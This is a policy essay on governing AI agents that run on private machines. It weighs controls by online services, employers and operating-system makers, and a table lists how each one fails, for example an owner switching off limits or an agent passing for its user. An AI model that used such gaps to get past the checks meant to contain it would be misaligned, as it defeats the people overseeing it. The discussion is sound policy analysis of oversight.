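*Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026) expresses a common concern that local agents are harder to see and govern. The concern is justified for a fully local agent on a private machine, because no provider receives its requests, no employer manages the machine, and the AI Act does not require its user to keep records.

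The usual reply is that agents still need other people's services. A bank can limit payments, a code host can require a second person to approve a change, and an employer can refuse logins from an unmanaged laptop. These controls don't require any knowledge of the model behind the agent, and they also cover people who misuse a service without AI.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the harm:

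- **Misuse of an online account:** the service can limit or stop it, as long as its rules don't depend on telling an agent from its user.
- **Damage to the user's own files:** the user bears most of the loss and has good reason to use a sandbox. There is little need for outside supervision.
- **Damage to an employer's or client's data on the laptop:** managed settings help if the employer controls the machine. A client usually has to rely on a contract.
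- **Preparation for an attack on others:** a fully local agent can write malicious software without leaving a record with anyone else. Outsiders may learn of it only when someone uses the software.

The last case is the strongest argument for new controls on local models or devices. It is also the hardest to address, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a device that reports them.

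Other people see the lack of outside oversight as a benefit, partly because it keeps confidential files away from a provider. A business may also worry that a provider will raise prices, withdraw a model or suspend its account by mistake. None of these decisions can stop an agent that runs a downloaded model on the business's own hardware.

A local agent can provide this independence and still have a strong sandbox. Outsiders need evidence of the sandbox's strength only where the agent's mistakes could affect them.

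### Operating-system makers as points of control

Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems that local agents run on, so they can restrict agents even when no model provider is involved. Phone operating systems already confine every app, and Microsoft helps companies find agents on staff computers. A government could also require operating-system makers to report or block agents and models it had not approved.

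| Control | What it helps with | How it fails | Cost to privacy and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system limits an agent's files, apps and network access | Model mistakes and prompt injection | The owner turns it off | Low if the rules and logs stay on the device |
| An employer lists and restricts agents on its machines | Unapproved agents at work | It misses unfamiliar programs and personal machines | The employer learns what its staff run |
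| An online service limits risky actions | Misuse of accounts | An agent passes for its user within the limits | The service may ask everyone for more proof of identity |
| The operating-system maker reports or blocks unapproved agents and models | Casual misuse by ordinary users | A determined user installs another system | High, because one company learns what people run and can exclude rivals |

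Limits on what an agent can access have the strongest justification. They protect people who don't know how to set up a sandbox, and they work offline. The operating system can enforce them without reading the user's documents or reporting the agent's actions to anyone.

Mandatory reporting would be much less effective for the burden it imposes. A list of known products, such as Microsoft's inventory, misses agents that people write themselves. To find those, an operating system would have to inspect the behaviour of every program, including many that have nothing to do with AI. Criminals could move to a version of Linux without the reporting feature, while most other people would stay under surveillance.

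A ban on unapproved models has the same weakness and would also require someone to maintain the list of approved ones. Operating-system makers sell their own assistants, so they would have a reason to approve competitors slowly. Disputes like Apple's with the EU could then arise over every outside agent. If only a few large companies could get their agents approved, users would lose much of the independence that local models offer.

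Governments can reduce this conflict by requiring operating-system makers to give rivals' agents the same permissions as their own assistants, with an independent body to settle disputes. They can also let owners of personal machines change the limits on them, while employers control the machines they own. A determined offender with a private computer would remain outside this system. Controls are more practical at the services and people the offender tries to attack.
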